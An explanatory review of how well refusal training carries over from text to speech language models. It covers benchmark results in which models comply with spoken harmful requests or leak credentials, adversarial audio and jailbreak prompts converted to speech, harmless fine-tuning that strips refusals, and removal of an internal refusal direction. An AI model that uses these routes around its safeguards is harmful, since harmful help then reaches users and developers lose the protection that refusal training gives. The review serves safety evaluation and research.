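# Do refusals learned in text carry over to speech? Safety transfer in speech language models

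## What is the safety transfer gap, and how is it measured?

A speech language model takes speech as input directly, without a separate transcription step. Developers usually build one by attaching audio parts to an existing text language model, which in most cases has already been trained to decline harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud. The safety transfer gap is the difference between how often the finished model complies with such requests when people speak them and how often it complies when people type them. A large gap means that refusals learned in text have not fully carried over to speech.

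### How speech reaches the language model

A typical speech language model has an audio encoder, a projector and a backbone, which is a text language model. The encoder turns the sound wave into a sequence of vectors, lists of numbers that each describe a short stretch of sound. The projector maps those vectors into the backbone's input space. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how text and speech inputs are combined. An embedding table supplies one vector of length d for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a typed prompt of N tokens becomes an N × d array. The projector's output for a recording is an L × d array, where L usually differs from N. The backbone takes the two arrays joined end to end and produces its answer one token at a time, as it would for a typed prompt.

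Designs differ in what the encoder passes on. Continuous features are more common, according to *A Survey on Speech Large Language Models for Understanding* (2024). These vectors can take any value, so two readings of one sentence give two different inputs. Other models match each stretch of sound to an entry in a fixed codebook and pass on the entry's number, called a discrete audio token, which makes speech look more like text. SpeechGPT, an open model from 2023, works this way. Its developers added audio tokens to the vocabulary of LLaMA, Meta's text model, and trained it further to learn a vector for each new token. Luo, Zhou and colleagues argue in *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) that discrete tokens may discard sounds that matter for safety, while continuous features keep those sounds but give an attacker more to exploit.

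A cascade instead runs a speech recogniser first and passes the transcript to a text model. The transcript omits the speaker's tone of voice, and each stage adds errors and delay. But if the transcript is correct, the text model receives the request as ordinary text, so its refusals don't need to transfer to speech.

After general language training, developers teach a model to decline harmful requests, a stage called refusal training. Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024), in *SpeechGuard*, note that the training examples typically come from red teams, people whose job is to find prompts that make a model misbehave. In a text model, all those examples enter through the embedding table. A spoken request may contain the same words, but different vectors enter the backbone, and nothing in the model's design guarantees that it will still refuse.

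Refusals learned in text might still carry over to speech. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that speech language models build internal text representations and depend on them for their answers. If a spoken request becomes something like text inside the backbone, refusals trained on text could apply to it. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) describes a less favourable case, a model in which audio falls in a region of the input space far from the boundary that refusal training drew between requests to answer and requests to decline. A second model in the same study behaved differently, so transfer has to be measured separately for each model.

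### The definition, and three questions that people confuse

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Researchers use the term even for a plain spoken request, one that somebody reads aloud with no attempt to disguise it or trick the model. For a matched set of requests, with the same content in both forms:

safety transfer gap = attack success rate in speech − attack success rate in text

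If a model complies with 30% of the requests in speech and 10% in text, the gap is 20 percentage points. A negative gap means that the model complies less often in speech. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) instead reports the loss of safety relative to the text result, so its figures are not interchangeable with a difference in points. Neither measure covers over-refusal, the declining of harmless requests, so a model that declined every spoken request would score very well on the gap despite being useless.

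Claims that a speech model is "unsafe" can rest on different comparisons. Researchers measure the safety transfer gap by giving one model the same requests in typed and spoken form. To test whether adding audio weakened the refusals that the backbone already had in text, they instead type the same requests into the original backbone and the speech language model.

*Audio Is the Achilles' Heel* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) reports both comparisons, which separates the effect of speech from earlier deterioration. The study put 350 harmful questions to several models, including Alibaba's Qwen-Audio. With typed questions, Qwen-Audio's backbone gave harmful answers in 7.1% of attempts and Qwen-Audio itself in 19.5%. With spoken questions, Qwen-Audio's rate rose to 56.7%. The 12.4-point difference between the two models was therefore present in text, and the further 37.2-point increase with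 speech is the safety transfer gap. A study that compared only the backbone in text with Qwen-Audio in speech would have attributed all 49.6 points to speech.

A small safety transfer gap does not show that a model can resist adversarial audio, which is sound deliberately altered to make a model comply. Peri and colleagues built a model that handled 97.5% of plain spoken harmful requests safely, but their altered recordings succeeded on 95.2% of the requests it had handled safely.

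### The usual test and what distorts it

Most tests start from an existing text benchmark. Researchers convert the written requests to audio with a speech synthesiser, play them to the model, and have another language model, the judge, label the answers. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes testing GPT-4o in roughly this way, by converting text safety tests to audio and scoring transcripts of the replies. The method takes little effort and automatically keeps the wording the same in text and speech.

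Using the same wording in text and speech is not enough for a valid comparison. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates support a conclusion only if they estimate comparable quantities and the instruments measure those quantities accurately. Even the choice of requests can make the measurement inaccurate. One published set of 160 "harmful" prompts that they examined included a question about using adult dating apps successfully, which a model can answer in text or speech without doing anything wrong.

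**Misheard words** are the most awkward distortion because they make a model look safer than it is. When a speaker asked SpeechGPT how to plagiarize an article without getting caught, it offered advice on writing a dialogue. *RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) calls an answer safe by accident if it is harmless because the model misunderstood the request. Of the eight models it tested, OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2 was the safest overall, but 9.9% of its responses were safe by accident. Poor comprehension can also make a model look safer in text. Yang and colleagues found that SALMONN-7B, an open speech language model, complied with 32.8% of plain typed questions, compared with 68.2% for its backbone, and they attributed the drop to irrelevant answers.

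Researchers can partly control for comprehension errors in several ways. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) run a speech recogniser over every synthetic clip and discard those with a word error rate above 5%. The filter removed 9.2% of their African English clips and 6.8% of their Indian English ones, but between 1.4% and 5.3% for the Chinese varieties, so the remaining clips under-represent some accents. The model under test may also misunderstand a clip that the recogniser transcribed correctly. Aloufi and colleagues instead check comprehension for each answer and compute attack success only over requests that the model understood. Another control is to use a cascade in which the text model receives the recogniser's transcript instead of the original wording, so that transcription errors affect both sides of the comparison.

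Many tests send typed text along with the recording. Yang and colleagues typed a request for detailed steps next to the spoken question. When they added the same request to the written questions, Qwen-Audio's harmful answers in text rose from 7.5% of attempts to 19.5%. The gap between speech and text was therefore 37.2 points; it would have been 49.2 against the bare written questions. Savoldi and colleagues had speakers record the harmful content and type a short follow-up question about it. They chose this design to reduce misunderstandings, but it means their benchmark contains no request delivered wholly in speech.

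**Repeated attempts.** A request that succeeds with probability p on one try succeeds at least once in K independent tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that at p = 1%, 392 tries raise the chance to 98%. Comparing many spoken tries with a single typed one could therefore show a gap even if the model were equally safe in both. Using equal numbers of tries doesn't entirely solve the problem, because the size of the gap still depends on whether attempts or questions are counted. Yang and colleagues asked each question five times and reported both the share of harmful attempts and the share of questions with at least one harmful answer. For Qwen2-Audio, the successor to Qwen-Audio, the gap is 17.2 points by attempt and 28.2 by question. For Qwen-Audio, it falls from 37.2 points by attempt to 33.2 by question, because the spoken rate was already high and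 had less room to rise.

OpenAI acknowledges that synthesised speech may not capture the intonation, background noise and cross-talk of real use. How much this matters is unclear. When Wang and colleagues repeated four of their tests with human recordings, the average scores changed by about 3 points. But the words in those tests were harmless and the risk lay in the sound, such as a child audible in the background, so the results are only indirect evidence about plain spoken requests. The choice between real and synthetic voices may matter more when testing accents. Savoldi and colleagues, who used real voices, found negligible or statistically insignificant bias against non-native English speakers in five of eight models, whereas earlier work with synthetic voices had reported strong accent effects.

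The attack success rate depends on where the judge sets the threshold for harm, because many answers are neither refusals nor usable help. Aloufi and colleagues sort answers into four levels: refusal, harmless answer without a refusal, risky answer with warnings, and plainly harmful answer. They count the last two as successful attacks. On spoken requests that it understood, Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal refused about 50% of the time and had an attack success rate of about 10%. Counting every non-refusal as a successful attack would have raised that rate to about 50%.

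Even with a fixed threshold, the judge makes mistakes. Suppose it flags a share h of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones. If the true attack success rate is a, the measured rate will on average be h·a + f·(1 − a). When h and f are the same for speech and text, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (h − f), so a judge with h = 0.9 and f = 0.1 shrinks a 20-point gap to 16. Unequal error rates are worse because they can produce a gap where none exists. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems with the same true rate of 50% are measured at 60% and 46%, although the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Answers to speech may differ from answers to text in length and style, so it is worth checking the judge against human labels separately for each.

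OpenAI runs a separate moderation model over transcripts of GPT-4o's audio input and output, and blocks some replies based on the results. A test of the finished product therefore measures the model and the filter together.

### A worked example: SpeechGPT

The SpeechGPT results in Peri and colleagues show how much depends on the choice of measure. They had people read aloud 180 harmful questions that two leading text models had both declined to answer, which gave 360 recordings at two sampling rates. Claude 2.1, a text model from Anthropic, judged whether each answer was safe and whether it was relevant to the question. A refusal counted as relevant.

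SpeechGPT's share of answers that were both safe and relevant fell from 53.3% in text to 43.9% in audio. Its share of safe answers rose from 53.3% to 61.3%, but its share of relevant answers fell from 97.8% to 73.9%. Counting only safe answers would make the model appear safer in audio.

By subtraction, relevant but unsafe answers made up 97.8 − 53.3 = 44.5% of all answers in text and 73.9 − 43.9 = 30.0% in audio, while safe but irrelevant answers made up 0% in text and 61.3 − 43.9 = 17.4% in audio. Among relevant answers only, the unsafe share was 44.5 / 97.8 = 45.5% in text and 30.0 / 73.9 = 40.6% in audio.

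| What counts as a failure | Text | Audio | Audio minus text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any unsafe answer | 46.7% | 38.7% | −8.0 points |
| An unsafe and relevant answer, out of all answers | 44.5% | 30.0% | −14.5 points |
| An unsafe answer, out of relevant answers only | 45.5% | 40.6% | −4.9 points |
| Anything other than a safe and relevant answer | 46.7% | 56.1% | +9.4 points |

Whether the safety transfer gap is positive or negative depends on the measure. Peri and colleagues count a response as jailbroken only if it is both unsafe and relevant. By that standard, SpeechGPT does much better in audio than in text, largely because it failed to follow so many of the spoken questions. The bottom row uses a stricter measure, which requires a response to be both safe and relevant, and SpeechGPT does worse in audio on that measure.

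The unsafe share of relevant answers is probably the most informative measure of transfer, since it covers only requests that SpeechGPT understood. It differs little between text and audio. The percentages are based on about 176 relevant answers in text and 266 in audio, so the standard error of the difference is roughly 5 points, as large as the difference itself. The two groups also contain different questions, because SpeechGPT understood some in text but not in audio. A cleaner comparison would include only the questions it understood in both.

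The judge's instructions classed a deliberate change of subject as irrelevant, so some of the answers in the 17.4% may have been evasions. The figure is best read as an upper bound on how often SpeechGPT was safe by accident.

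## How often do speech models answer what they would refuse in text?

The safety transfer gap varies widely between models. In tests of plain spoken requests, it reaches 49 points for LLaMA-Omni, an open model from 2024, while a few other models comply less often in speech than in text. For most models that refuse reliably in text, the gap is only a few points, although some test designs have produced larger ones.

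### Early open models and GPT-4o

The most alarming early figure comes from Yang and colleagues, who reported in October 2024 that four open speech language models had an average attack success rate of 69% on spoken questions. That counts a question as a success if at least one of five attempts produced a harmful answer. By the same count, the models already answered 52% of the questions when the researchers typed them, so the average gap is about 17 points. Rates per attempt are lower:

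| Model | Backbone, typed | Speech language model, typed | Speech language model, spoken | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 7.1% | 19.5% | 56.7% | 37.2 points |
| Qwen2-Audio | 7.1% | 10.9% | 28.1% | 17.2 points |
| SALMONN-7B | 61.7% | 50.5% | 52.1% | 1.6 points |
| SALMONN-13B | 61.8% | 62.6% | 68.8% | 6.2 points |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | – | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.3 points |

Only the two Qwen models are good evidence of lost refusals, because the text model they share rarely gave a harmful answer. The SALMONN models use versions of Vicuna, a text model without safety alignment, which gave harmful answers in more than 60% of attempts. The small gaps between the SALMONN models and Vicuna are therefore weak evidence about transfer, and the SALMONN models' high rates of harmful answers raise the 69% average.

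The opening words of the answers suggest that Qwen-Audio refused even less often than its rate implies. Qwen2-Audio's safe answers to spoken questions mostly began with an apology or an explicit refusal, but Qwen-Audio and the SALMONN models began safe and harmful answers in much the same way. Yang and colleagues concluded that models with this pattern tend to answer everything, and that many of their answers count as safe only because they are irrelevant.

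Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro stayed below 0.5% in every condition. Yang and colleagues offer two possible reasons: Google trained it on several kinds of input from the start, and a separate safety filter helps it block harmful requests. Their results can't distinguish between the two.

OpenAI's test of GPT-4o, published in August 2024, also found a small gap. OpenAI classed 5% of the answers to typed requests as unsafe, and 7% of the answers to spoken ones. GPT-4o avoided refusing harmless requests in 81% of the typed tests and 82% of the spoken ones, so the gap was not small because the model refused more spoken requests overall. OpenAI also played requests in 27 English voices from a wide range of countries and found no difference in refusals between voices.

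Few developers publish such a comparison. In their 2026 review of the documentation for 38 speech-capable models, Savoldi and colleagues found that it reported a safety evaluation and the languages covered for only 11. For just three of the 11, including Phi-4-Multimodal, the review lists both text and speech among the inputs tested. For Gemini 3, it lists text and images but not speech. Most public knowledge of the gap therefore comes from academic benchmarks.

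### Twelve models on the same requests

*JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the widest comparison, giving 246 plain harmful requests to 12 models as text and as synthetic speech. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (safest) to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack. The average attack success rate was 17.0% in text and 21.5% in speech.

| Model | Text | Speech | Gap |
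|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | 9.6% | 58.9% | +49.3 points |
| VITA-1.0 | 12.6% | 41.5% | +28.9 points |
| Freeze-Omni | 9.8% | 13.0% | +3.2 points |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.8% | 3.3% | +2.5 points |
| DiVA | 5.3% | 7.7% | +2.4 points |
| VITA-1.5 | 12.6% | 14.6% | +2.0 points |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 4.1% | 5.7% | +1.6 points |
| GLM-4-Voice | 18.7% | 19.5% | +0.8 points |
| SALMONN-13B | 38.2% | 38.6% | +0.4 points |
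| Qwen2-Audio | 6.9% | 7.3% | +0.4 points |
| SpeechGPT | 29.8% | 20.7% | −9.1 points |
| Spirit LM | 56.1% | 27.2% | −28.9 points |

The average gap of 4.5 points describes almost none of these models. Eight of them have gaps between 0.4 and 3.2 points. LLaMA-Omni avoided a harmful answer to 90.4% of the requests in text but only 41.1% in speech, and VITA-1.0 fell from 87.4% to 58.5%. SpeechGPT and Spirit LM look safer in speech, but Peng and colleagues put this down to poor performance on audio. (They also give a second figure for GLM-4-Voice in speech, 26.4%, which would make its gap 7.7 points. Only the 19.5% in the table fits their overall average.)

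A gap of two points on 246 requests is about five requests, too few to establish a gap for any single model. But all eight small differences are in the same direction, so models are probably slightly more likely to answer in speech what they would refuse in text. GPT-4o answered 2 of the requests in text and 8 in speech. This gap is close to the one OpenAI reported, and provides an outside check on OpenAI's result.

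Six of the models, including GPT-4o-Audio and LLaMA-Omni, require an audio input, so Peng and colleagues attached a second of silence to their typed requests. The silence may have changed these models' text results and hidden part of the gap between text and speech. When Yang and colleagues attached silence or meaningless noise to typed questions, Qwen-Audio's attack success rate, measured by question, changed by up to 32.6 points.

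**Qwen2-Audio** gave harmful answers to 7.3% of these spoken requests but in 28.1% of the spoken attempts in the earlier study. The two studies nearly agree on plain typed requests, at 6.9% and 6.6%, so the disagreement is mostly about speech. They used different questions, and several other choices pushed the earlier rate up or may have done so:

- Yang and colleagues typed a request for detailed steps beside each recording. Peng and colleagues delivered the whole request as audio.
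- Yang and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 1.0, which lets a model choose less likely words. Peng and colleagues always took the likeliest word, which may favour a model's habitual refusal.
- Yang and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a classifier that labels answers as safe or unsafe. Under the five-point scale, an answer could engage with a harmful request, score 3 and still count as a failure for the attacker.

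The typed instruction is probably the most important of these, although neither study isolated its effect in speech. Yang and colleagues used the same sampling and judge for typed questions, where Qwen2-Audio's rate was only 10.9%, so those choices alone cannot explain the much higher rate for speech. The typed questions also included the request for steps, but next to the harmful words. In the spoken version, the model received only a harmless instruction as text and received the harmful part as audio.

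Results for plain requests also don't predict how models respond to spoken prompts written to trick them. Peng and colleagues converted four kinds of these prompts from text to speech. On average, persuasive rewordings succeeded slightly more often in speech (90.4%) than in text (86.3%), counting an attempt as successful if any of 40 versions worked. Prompts that embed the request in layers of fiction succeeded less often in speech (21.8%) than in text (36.8%). Wang and colleagues found that prompts written to trick models weakened refusals more in text than in speech. They suggest that models write longer, more detailed harmful answers in text and give short refusals more often in speech.

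### Two studies from 2026 that seem to disagree

Wang and colleagues tested eight model variants in English and Chinese and concluded that refusals of openly harmful requests carry over to speech with little loss. The open models and GPT-4o-Audio all refused more than 91% of these requests. Gemini-3-Pro had the lowest rate, 82.5% on English text, but refused 92.1% on clean audio. Some of that improvement could be due to the model misunderstanding the audio, since the scoring doesn't separately count answers that are safe by accident.

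The results were very different for credentials, such as account numbers and the secret keys that programs use to log in. Each request contained a credential and asked the model to repeat, format, check or save it, and the model was supposed to avoid restating it. Gemini-3-Pro restated it in 23.9% of cases in text, 77.7% on clean audio, and 81.2% on audio with varied voices and background sounds. Gemini-3-Flash's rate rose from 68.5% in text to 89.8% on clean audio. The open models restated credentials slightly less often on clean audio than in text, although all of them did so more than 60% of the time in both. Among the models with results for both text and audio, only Google's did worse on audio. GPT-4o-Audio had no text result for comparison.

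Mishearing does not explain these leaks, since Gemini-3-Flash recognised the sensitive content in 98.0% of the clean English recordings and still leaked it in 88.8% of them. Some of the leaks may be harmless, because someone who dictates an account number and asks for it to be formatted may well want it back. Even so, the researchers applied the same rule to text and speech, and Gemini-3-Pro followed it far more often in text.

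A cascade would pass such a request to Gemini-3-Pro as text, and the model leaks much less in text. Cascades are also competitive for general use. *AHELM* (Lee, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 speech language models with three cascades that used GPT-4o as the text model. The best cascade outranked nine of the 14 on an overall score covering ten aspects, from speech perception to safety.

Savoldi and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion than Wang and colleagues. RedVox contains human recordings in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Depending on the model, 10% to 44% of answers to spoken requests were unsafe or "controversial", their label for answers that are neither harmless nor clearly harmful. Speech was the most vulnerable form of input overall. In most of the open models, unsafe and controversial answers were least common with text alone, more common with text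 and non-speech audio, and most common with speech.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Across all the audio and speech inputs in RedVox, Mistral's open model Voxtral gave clearly unsafe answers 21% of the time, and Phi-4-Multimodal 16%. Wang and colleagues tested neither model. Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni is the only model that appears in both studies under the same name, and it did well in both. In RedVox it gave unsafe answers only 3.4% of the time and was the only open model that didn't follow the general pattern.

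The requests differ too. About 31% of the released RedVox entries concern stereotypes, such as a claim that women are less logical than men, followed by a question about whether it is true. Models seldom refuse such questions outright, and controversial answers were most common in this category. In a separate fairness test, Wang and colleagues asked models to choose between two people who differed only in a stated characteristic such as gender. The Gemini models stayed neutral less often in speech than in text, by 4 to 25 points.

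Different scoring methods widen the difference further. Across RedVox, 11% of answers were controversial and 8% were unsafe, so borderline cases make up most of the combined rate. Phi-4-Multimodal, for example, had the 44% rate in RedVox but an attack success rate of only about 10% on the four-level scale that Aloufi and colleagues used.

Language probably contributes as well, though the evidence conflicts. Models gave unsafe answers to 5.1% of the English entries in RedVox and 10.0% of the non-English entries. Peng and colleagues, who used machine translation and synthetic speech, found that harmful answers were less common outside English and suspected that the models had too little training in those languages. Human voices are a less likely explanation. When Peng and colleagues had six people record requests, the average attack success rate was 21.5%, compared with 22.1% for the standard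 synthetic voice.

The comparison between speech and text in RedVox is also imperfect. The spoken requests come with a typed follow-up question, whereas the text version is entirely written. Participants prepared the two separately, so the wording can differ, and some of the apparent effect of speech may be due to phrasing.

A cleaner comparison in the same study uses identical text with and without a recording of silence or background noise. Adding the recording raised Voxtral's share of unsafe and controversial answers by up to 20 percentage points. This result and the earlier Qwen-Audio result are good evidence that an audio input can weaken refusals in some open models even when the audio contains no request.

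OpenAI, Peng and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues delivered the whole request as speech, and found small gaps in most models for openly harmful requests. Yang and colleagues and Savoldi and colleagues put the harmful content in the recording and a short, harmless-looking instruction in the text, and found larger gaps in several open models. Splitting a request this way may make it harder for a model to recognise that it should refuse. This is only a hypothesis, because none of the five studies gave the same model the same requests in both forms. The question matters in practice because some products let people upload a recording and type a question about it, while others only let them talk.

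### Risks that only the voice reveals

Wang and colleagues also tested requests whose words are harmless but whose sound signals a risk. In one set, a child asks a question such as how to use a power drill, and the model should recognize that the speaker is a child and suggest adult supervision. GPT-4o-Audio answered all of these requests directly, and Gemini-3-Pro answered 59.5% of them directly, even though the researchers had told the models that the speaker and background might matter. The main problem in the stronger models is failing to act on the child's voice, rather than failing to detect it. Qwen3-Omni could tell a child from an adult 90.0% of the time when asked, but took the child into account in only 0.5% of its answers. When the researchers added a written note that the speaker was a child, Gemini-3-Pro's share of appropriate answers rose from 39.5% to 85.0%. These failures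 differ from the safety transfer gap because the words alone give a model no reason to refuse in either text or speech.

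## Why do refusals carry over in some models and not in others?

Refusals seem to carry over when a spoken request produces much the same activity inside the backbone as its typed version. Most of the evidence comes from models that already refuse spoken requests. The most direct experiment did not include LLaMA-Omni, the model with the widest gap between text and speech, so it is still unclear why that model fails.

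A large gap between refusal in text and in speech has three main explanations, and more than one may apply to the same model. The projector may map speech to a part of the backbone's input space that refusal training never covered. Training on audio may damage the backbone's ability to refuse. Or the backbone may keep that ability while speech fails to trigger it.

### Speech may land in the wrong place

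If the projector places speech far from the vectors of typed text, the backbone may respond the same way to harmful and harmless speech. To test for this, Peng and colleagues plotted the internal representations of three models in two dimensions. Harmful and harmless speech formed a single cluster in LLaMA-Omni, whose attack success rate was far higher in speech than in text. They stayed separate in Qwen2-Audio, whose rate was nearly the same for speech and text.

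The third model, GLM-4-Voice, had a gap of less than one point. It uses discrete audio tokens, and its developers trained it on sequences that interleave audio and text tokens. Peng and colleagues suggest that discrete tokens are closer to text and may therefore inherit more of the backbone's safety, while models that map continuous features into the input space still need safety training on audio. But Qwen2-Audio takes continuous features and its gap was just as small, so a small gap does not require discrete tokens.

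The plots can't establish a cause. A backbone's vectors have thousands of dimensions, so two groups that overlap in a two-dimensional plot may be easy to separate along a direction the plot omits. The three models also differ in backbone, training data and much else. Even a real separation could be a result of refusal rather than its cause, since a model's internal state is different when it is about to refuse than when it is about to answer. The position of speech also doesn't determine the size of the gap, because Qwen2-Audio's gap was much larger when Yang and colleagues typed an instruction beside each recording.

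Changing a model's activations (its internal vectors) gives better evidence than plotting them. *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (2026) reports that non-text inputs shift activations, and that larger shifts are associated with weaker separation between harmful and harmless requests and more successful attacks. When the researchers counteracted the estimated shift, the separation returned and the models became safer. This supports the idea that the shift helps cause the safety failures, although the claim is about non-text inputs in general rather than speech specifically. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* describes a similar problem with images, which move activations in a direction associated with safe requests and lead models to underestimate harm.

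### Training on audio may weaken refusal itself

Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) can weaken refusals even when the data are harmless. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed this in GPT-3.5 Turbo, a text model, using ordinary instructions and answers. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found the same effect in Llama 2 and Mistral after training on maths, sentiment and code. It treats the loss as catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an old skill while learning a new one.

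Building a speech language model can involve the same risk. *The Alignment Curse* (Chen, Yu et al., 2026) describes a typical sequence in which developers first train the audio encoder and projector with the backbone frozen, then unfreeze the backbone and train it on mixed data. Such training may have weakened Qwen-Audio's refusals, since the model gave more harmful answers than its backbone even to typed questions. General ability can suffer too. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (Cuervo et al., 2026) attributes the weaker language understanding of speech models to both forgetting and a mismatch between speech and text.

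*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* tests how further audio training affects finished models. The researchers fine-tuned Audio Flamingo 3, Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni on four sets of harmless recordings, including spoken factual questions from 11 English accent regions. They froze the audio encoders and changed only the backbones. They then played each model 520 harmful requests in synthesised speech and used a classifier to label the answers.

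In some runs they chose the training recordings at random. In others they ranked the recordings by how close their vectors lay to those of harmful requests, and trained on the closest quarter, half or three quarters. The table gives the attack success rates after training on the factual questions:

| Model | Before | Random recordings | Closest recordings, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.6% | 2.9% to 32.7% | 87.1% |
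| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7% | 13.8% to 24.6% | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2% | 5.2% to 12.3% | 37.7% |

Random recordings raised the rate in eight of nine runs, so the basic effect doesn't depend on careful selection. The recordings closest to harmful requests also weren't suspicious to a human listener. For example, a question about when the polio vaccine was developed lay near a request for help with hacking.

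The researchers argue that each model's encoder and projector determine which recordings do the most damage. Recordings with similar meaning did the most damage to Kimi-Audio, while similar sound mattered more for Qwen2.5-Omni. This finding looks less certain because the rates don't follow a steady trend. When the researchers selected Kimi-Audio's training data by sound, the rate was 34.6% with a quarter of the recordings, 1.5% with half and 19.2% with three quarters. Adding café noise to the recordings that had produced the 87.1% rate reduced it to 1.0%.

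Whether training on audio or text does more damage also differs between models. Training Audio Flamingo 3 on the quarter of the recordings closest in meaning raised its rate to 20.2%, while training it on transcripts of the same recordings lowered the rate to 2.1%. Qwen2.5-Omni's rate was higher after training on the transcripts (16.4%) than on the audio (9.4%).

According to the researchers, the fine-tuned models still recognise harmful requests but stop refusing them. They tracked the refusal direction, along which a model's activations differ between requests it refuses and requests it answers. In a late layer of Audio Flamingo 3, the average position along this direction fell from about 186 to 34 in the run with the 20.2% rate, and to 8 in the run with the 32.1% rate. Training on transcripts largely preserved this position in the quarter-data run. The measurement for Qwen2.5-Omni is much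 less reliable because that model had complied with only one of the 520 requests before fine-tuning, so its direction comes from comparing 519 refusals with a single answer.

The evidence that recognition of harm survives is indirect. A frozen encoder produces the same output as before, but this does not show that the backbone still uses that output for this purpose. Scores on a spoken reasoning test changed by between −5.3 and +0.7 points, which at least rules out a general collapse in ability.

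One of the study's two defences, a written instruction to refuse harmful requests placed before the conversation, provides better evidence. With this instruction, Kimi-Audio's rate fell from 65.6% to zero, Audio Flamingo 3's from 24.4% to zero and Qwen2.5-Omni's from 30.1% to 0.6%. To refuse only harmful requests, a model must still be able to distinguish them from harmless ones. However, the test used only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would have scored just as well.

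The other defence is to train on the harmless recordings farthest from harmful requests. In every comparison, this made Audio Flamingo 3 safer than it had been before fine-tuning. It mostly helped Kimi-Audio when the researchers chose recordings by meaning. It failed for Qwen2.5-Omni, whose rate still rose from 0.2% to between 1.7% and 10.8%.

All three models refused most harmful spoken requests before this extra training, even though their developers had already trained them heavily on audio. The study therefore shows that audio training can remove refusals, but not that it caused the gaps between text and speech in earlier models. General damage to refusal is also a poor explanation for LLaMA-Omni's gap, because the model would then have complied with more harmful requests in text as well, though damage confined to speech remains possible.

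### Refusal may belong to the backbone

Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, tested which parts of a model's internal activity its refusals of spoken requests depend on. They synthesised 588 harmful requests and paired each with a harmless prompt on the same subject, such as how security staff contain malicious software. They mainly studied Qwen2.5-Omni, whose backbone has 28 layers, each transforming the vectors from the one before. The experiment has three steps.

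1. Find a direction. At each layer they tested, Foo and Lee record the activation at the last position of every prompt, where the model is about to start its answer. They average the activations for harmful prompts (μH) and for harmless ones (μB), subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length one:

   r = (μH − μB) / ‖μH − μB‖

2. Remove it. For an activation x, the product x·r measures how far x extends along r. They subtract that part and rescale what remains to the original length:

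   x⊥ = x − (x·r)r

   They do this at every position in the prompt, but in only one layer at a time.

3. Measure the effect. A refusal usually opens with a word such as "I'm" or "Sorry", and a compliant answer with one such as "Sure" or "Here". The model gives each possible first token t a score z(t), and the refusal margin compares the two groups:

   G = log Σ e^z(t) over refusal openers − log Σ e^z(t) over compliance openers

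A margin of zero means the two groups of openers are equally likely. To check that the direction was not specific to particular topics, Foo and Lee computed it on some categories of harm and measured its effect on four others, including fraud and drugs.

Removing the direction at layer 16 of Qwen2.5-Omni lowered the average margin by 7.10, from 6.85 to −0.25. This means refusal openers went from about 940 times as likely as compliance openers to slightly less likely. Removing the corresponding direction at the projector changed the margin by −0.013, about as much as removing a random direction. Removing a 16-dimensional set of directions there changed it by −0.14.

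The audio still matters. Setting the encoder's output to zero lowered the margin by 4.7 in a small test of 16 recordings. But no single direction that Foo and Lee tested at the projector controls refusal the way the layer-16 direction does. They could not rule out a more complicated mechanism in the audio parts.

The experiment also shows why separate clusters are weak evidence. At layer 8, position along the fitted direction separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, but removing that direction changed the margin by only −0.10. A model can therefore contain information about harm at a layer where removing it has little effect on refusal.

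To test whether speech and text share a direction, Foo and Lee fitted one on typed prompts that bypassed the audio parts. Removing this text direction while the model processed speech had 0.99 of the effect of removing the speech direction. The reverse test gave 0.73, so the overlap is large but incomplete. When they fitted the direction on speech and tested it on paraphrased recordings, 0.75 of the effect remained, so shared wording can't explain all of it. The model may still be relying on an internal transcript of the speech. *SARSteer* (2025), however, concludes that directions for steering a model towards refusal have to come from text.

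The size of the layer-16 effect depends heavily on which harmless prompts are used for comparison. The harmful prompts were natural commands, but the harmless ones came from templates, so part of the direction may reflect phrasing. With naturally worded harmless prompts, the effect shrank from −7.10 to −1.79. It was still about 60 times the effect at layer 8, so the conclusion about where the effect occurs is more reliable than the original estimate of its size.

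The margin also covers only the first token, and a model can begin as if to comply and still refuse. Foo and Lee checked the full answers in five models:

| Model | Refused before removal | Change in margin | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 100% | −7.10 | 75% |
| Voxtral | 60% | −5.56 | 49% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68% | −4.22 | 24% |
| Ultravox | 83% | −7.69 | 10% |
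| DeSTA2.5 | 87% | −6.03 | 0% |

In all five models, the largest effects were in the middle or late layers of the backbone. The margin for Audio Flamingo 3 is not comparable with the others because the researchers fitted and tested its direction on the same prompts. Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 started with the highest margins, 13.12 and 8.18, so removing the direction may have left them still leaning towards refusal. DeSTA2.5 is also a special case because it receives a transcript along with the audio and its developers kept the backbone frozen.

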